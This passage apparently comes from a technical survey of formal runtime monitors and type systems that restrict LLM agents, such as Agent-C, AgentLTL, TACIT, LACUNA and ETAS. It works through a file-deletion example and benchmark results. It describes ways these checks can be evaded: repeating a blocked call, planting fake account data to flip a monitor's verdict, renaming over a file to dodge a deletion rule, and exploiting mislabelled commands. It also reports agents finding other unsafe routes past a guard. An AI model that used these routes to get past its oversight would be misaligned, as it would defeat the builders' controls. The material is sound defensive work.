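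Some rules, such as "the agent eventually reports every deletion", can't fail partway through a run, because the agent might still send the report. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, interprets formulas over finite traces, so this rule fails if the trace ends with a deletion unreported.

### Checking order while the agent runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each tool call as the model generates it. Its rule language has five basic forms: Before, After, Seq (one call followed by another), Forall and Exists. The office rule might be:

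```
before(
  delete_file(path = p), True,
  f: list_files(folder = "reports"),
  state(has_duplicate(p)) == true
)
```

The builder would supply `has_duplicate`, a function that reads the folder without changing it. Agent-C runs it just before the deletion, so this rule would block the call if a colleague had already moved `q3.pdf`. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, which excludes the case where a colleague moves the file between the check and the deletion.

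After the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. Z3, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true, then determines whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the trace still complies with that call added. But Agent-C can't force the model to make the calls that the rules still require. If the office agent stops before sending a required report, Agent-C can only mark the run as ending in error.

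They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The table shows percentages without and with Agent-C.

| Model and setting | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 / 100 | 25.5 / 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 / 100 | 76.5 / 80.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 / 100 | 71.0 / 73.6 |
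| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 / 100 | 42.0 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 / 100 | 38.0 / 42.8 |

The 100 percent figures follow from the theorem, so they test the software, not whether the formal rules capture the company's policy. The last column favours Agent-C because an agent got no credit for issuing the right refund if it had looked up the order before identifying the customer. In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated user wanted something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the intended harm in 29 percent of these without Agent-C and in none with it. The checks increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

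Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of first-order LTL rules to measure, enforce and train. Their software records each typed call's name, arguments, result and position. Each rule has a weight, and a trace's score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all rules)

Suppose "list before deleting" has a weight of 5, "report every deletion" 3 and "send at most one email" 2. An office agent that breaks only the last rule scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and one that breaks only the first, by deleting the corrected table, still scores 0.5. A builder who wants to prevent every such deletion therefore needs to enforce "list before deleting" separately.

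They tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, using arithmetic tools with names such as `tool_a`. In one setting, the harness blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. This improved the average score of five models. In a harsher setting, repeated violations ended the run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 with warnings, but fell to 0.53 when violations could end the run. In their table, three models scored lowest in the harsher setting, although they report four in the text. The warning setting suits procedures in which a mistake does little harm. In the office, it would let the agent delete `q3-final.pdf` by repeating the blocked call.

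The score made up half of the training reward, and the rest came from correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On two kinds of procedure absent from training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent and its average score from 0.63 to 0.80. Its accuracy also rose by 38 percentage points when familiar procedures used unfamiliar tool names, so it had learned more than a list of names. Elkoussy and Perez trained only this one small model, and arithmetic tools are much more orderly than office work.

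Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always lead agents to do useful work. Dantas and colleagues cite a τ-bench study in which a guard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Agent-C did much better on τ-bench, possibly because it blocks every call that would break its rules and has the model write another.

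### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026) tested temporal rules on existing records instead of running agents. They used MonPoly, a program that checks logs against rules written in metric first-order temporal logic, which can include time limits such as "the user consented within the last 24 hours". The records came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which tool calls that each look harmless lead up to a harmful one.

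Each of the five general rules requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying something, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing a setting. The table shows how often agents broke at least one rule.

| Records | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
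| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Kekatos and colleagues consider 29.3 percent too high for automatic blocking. The logic contributed little to these results, because users in AgentDojo cannot approve anything after the first message. Without approvals in the trace, the rule "no transfer without approval" flags every transfer, as a list of risky words would. In τ-bench, where users reply during the task, 52.5 percent of traces contained an approval before a change.

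The general rules also omit the calls' arguments, so any deletion passes if an approval came earlier in the same attack. In the office, approval to delete `q3-copy.pdf` would also cover deleting `q3-final.pdf`.

A more specific rule for the banking tasks allowed transfers only to recipients who had already appeared in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of 25 harmless runs, while detection fell only from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. But an attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line that looked like account data, which reversed the verdict in 94 percent of the 403 runs the rule had flagged. This attack never worked when the monitor accepted only recipients whose names came back from a lookup the agent had made, and detection stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the monitor.

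### Letting a compiler reject the program

A compiler can check an agent's script before any of it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala 3. A program can cause an effect only if it holds the matching capability, a value that grants access to something such as a folder or the network. Programs can't forge capabilities, and the compiler tracks which ones each function uses.

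Their system, TACIT, wraps confidential data in a container that accepts only functions without capabilities. For a salary file, this might look as follows:

```
val salaries = readClassified("salaries.csv")
salaries.map(text => total(text))      // accepted
salaries.map(text => sendEmail(text))  // rejected before it runs
```

The total also stays inside the container, so the agent can't email it. The agent can still email a report about duplicates, whereas SEAgent's rule, described earlier, would block that email once the agent had read the salaries. A builder could enforce the duplicate rule similarly. If only `list_files` can create a value of type `Duplicate`, and `delete_file` accepts only that type, a script that deletes `q3-final.pdf` does not compile.

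Odersky and colleagues gave two models a project with secret files, in 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets. With the container, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5 percent of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6 percent. The guarantee does not cover leaks through timing, as when a program runs longer if a secret begins with "A". It also does not cover outside programs that the script starts.

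The restrictions hardly affected performance on ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, three models completed 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks when writing Scala than when using ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 repaired 41.7 percent of the software bugs, down from 43.3 percent.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also use capabilities, but let the model write parts of the program that runs the agent. The program contains gaps, each with a specified result type. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler accepts or rejects that code as a whole. Suppose a script deletes 42 files and then passes a number to `send_email`, which requires text. Ordinary Python would delete the files before reaching the error, whereas LACUNA rejects the script before it deletes anything. A script that compiles can still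 stop halfway, for example if the mail server is down.

LACUNA compared less favorably with ordinary tool calls than TACIT did. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 76.0 percent with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point drop is large, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 33.2 to 29.1 percent with LACUNA. The compiler rejected 22.4 percent of DeepSeek's code on retail tasks, and a model that is worse at programming loses more time to such rejections. TACIT's results suggest that types alone need not reduce task completion this much, although the two papers tested different models.

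In 1,898 AgentDojo attack trials across two models, 8 attacks succeeded with LACUNA and 1 with TACIT. The comparison includes no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many attacks would have failed without either system. Both systems restrict an agent only as much as the capabilities the builder grants it, so if the office script may delete any file in the folder, code that deletes `q3-final.pdf` compiles.

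*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language in which the type of an agent or workflow lists the effects it may request. A separate rule can require effects to happen in a certain order. In the office, `Files.list >> Files.delete` would mean that the first deletion must come after a listing. The compiler checks the possible paths through the program and adds a run-time monitor where it can't determine whether the rule holds. The rule applies even in a test mode that only simulates deleting files, so a builder can find an ordering mistake before it does damage.

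ETAS rules order types of operation but don't name individual files, so one listing would permit the deletion of `q3-final.pdf`. Similarly, a rule that approval must come before a change is satisfied once the agent has asked, even if the user says no, so the program has to check the answer separately. Tan and colleagues prove that every run satisfies its ordering rules if all outside effects pass through the ETAS runtime. In small safety tests, the compiler accepted two valid programs and rejected four faulty ones, and a coding agent behaved as expected in ten scripted scenarios. They don't report an attack benchmark or compare task completion with an ordinary agent's.

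### When the events are wrong

These theorems cover only declared events, but the files in the folder can change in other ways. Suppose the builder adds a `move_file` tool and the agent uses it to rename `q3-copy.pdf` to `q3-final.pdf`, overwriting the corrected table. The duplicate rule still holds because the trace contains no deletion. ShellPlan's guarantee similarly depends on each utility behaving as its specification states.

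The text-to-action mapping can also put a false event in the trace. For rules that require a customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval. If the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls the tool, the trace contains an approval the customer never gave, and Agent-C allows the next step.

Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to event types by searching for words in the tools' names. These assignments agreed exactly with hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools. An early version treated "ack" as a sign of approval, so it also picked up tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a related error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

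With typed tools, the builder can check a short table of labels once. Shell commands may need a classifier that labels each one as it arrives, and small error rates then add up. If each label has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label in a trace of 50 events is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395, or 39.5 percent.

If a classifier has an independent 1 percent chance of mislabelling each event, the chance of at least one error in 200 events is 86.6 percent. Many wrong labels do no harm, such as a search labelled as a read. But if the classifier labels one deletion as a read, the monitor can't apply a rule about deletions to it. The same risk arises when semantic clusters serve as events. Real errors are seldom independent, because a classifier that misreads an unusual deletion command will probably misread it every time. An attacker can then reuse that command.

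### Probabilistic guarantees

A partial answer is to prove that violations are improbable. If each label has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance of any error in n labels is at most nε, even if the errors are related. To guarantee a chance of at most 1 percent over 50 labels, ε must be at most 0.02 percent. A builder who checks N randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes can be 95 percent confident that ε is below about 3/N, so confirming 0.02 percent would require checking about 15,000 labels. Researchers call guarantees of this form "probably approximately correct". They cover only commands like those in the sample, so they may not hold when an attacker chooses the commands.

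Another approach estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later in the run. Dantas and colleagues give ProbGuard as an example, a monitor that forecasts violations and warns early. Such monitors can use a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that after listing the folder, the office agent deletes a duplicate and finishes in 90 percent of past runs, lists the folder again in 8 percent, and tries to delete an unlisted file in 2 percent. The chance x of an eventual violation satisfies

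x = 0.02 + 0.08x

so x is about 2.2 percent. A monitor with a limit of 2 percent would ask the user before the agent deletes anything. The estimate may no longer hold after the builder changes the model or the tools.

### Wrong rules and free text

A proof can also be correct but use the wrong rule, such as the first formula, which let the agent delete both copies. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C rules. An agent completed as many tasks under those rules as under the handwritten ones. A person should still test translated rules on traces that the rules ought to reject.

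Formal rules can check some properties of free text. They can limit an email's length, forbid certain words or require that every file name in the email came from a tool's output. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule like the last one on answers about software projects. An answer that names nothing passes automatically. When they told models to answer only from evidence, the two larger models passed more often, but most of their additional passing answers were refusals.

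An email can also pass this test and still be false. For example, "`q3-copy.pdf` contains the corrected table" uses a file name from the listing, but the corrected table is in `q3-final.pdf`. Whether a message is true, misleading or a disguised request for payment depends on its meaning, which these rules don't capture. In about 29 percent of the STAC attacks, the harm lay in the text or in how the agent treated a tool's output. On R-Judge, a benchmark with many such cases, the rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6 percent of unsafe records and wrongly flagged 16.3 percent of safe ones.

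A classifier could label an email as a payment request, and a temporal rule could then require approval before the agent sends it. A proof that the agent follows this rule would cover only emails with that label, so a payment request that the classifier missed would still go out without approval.
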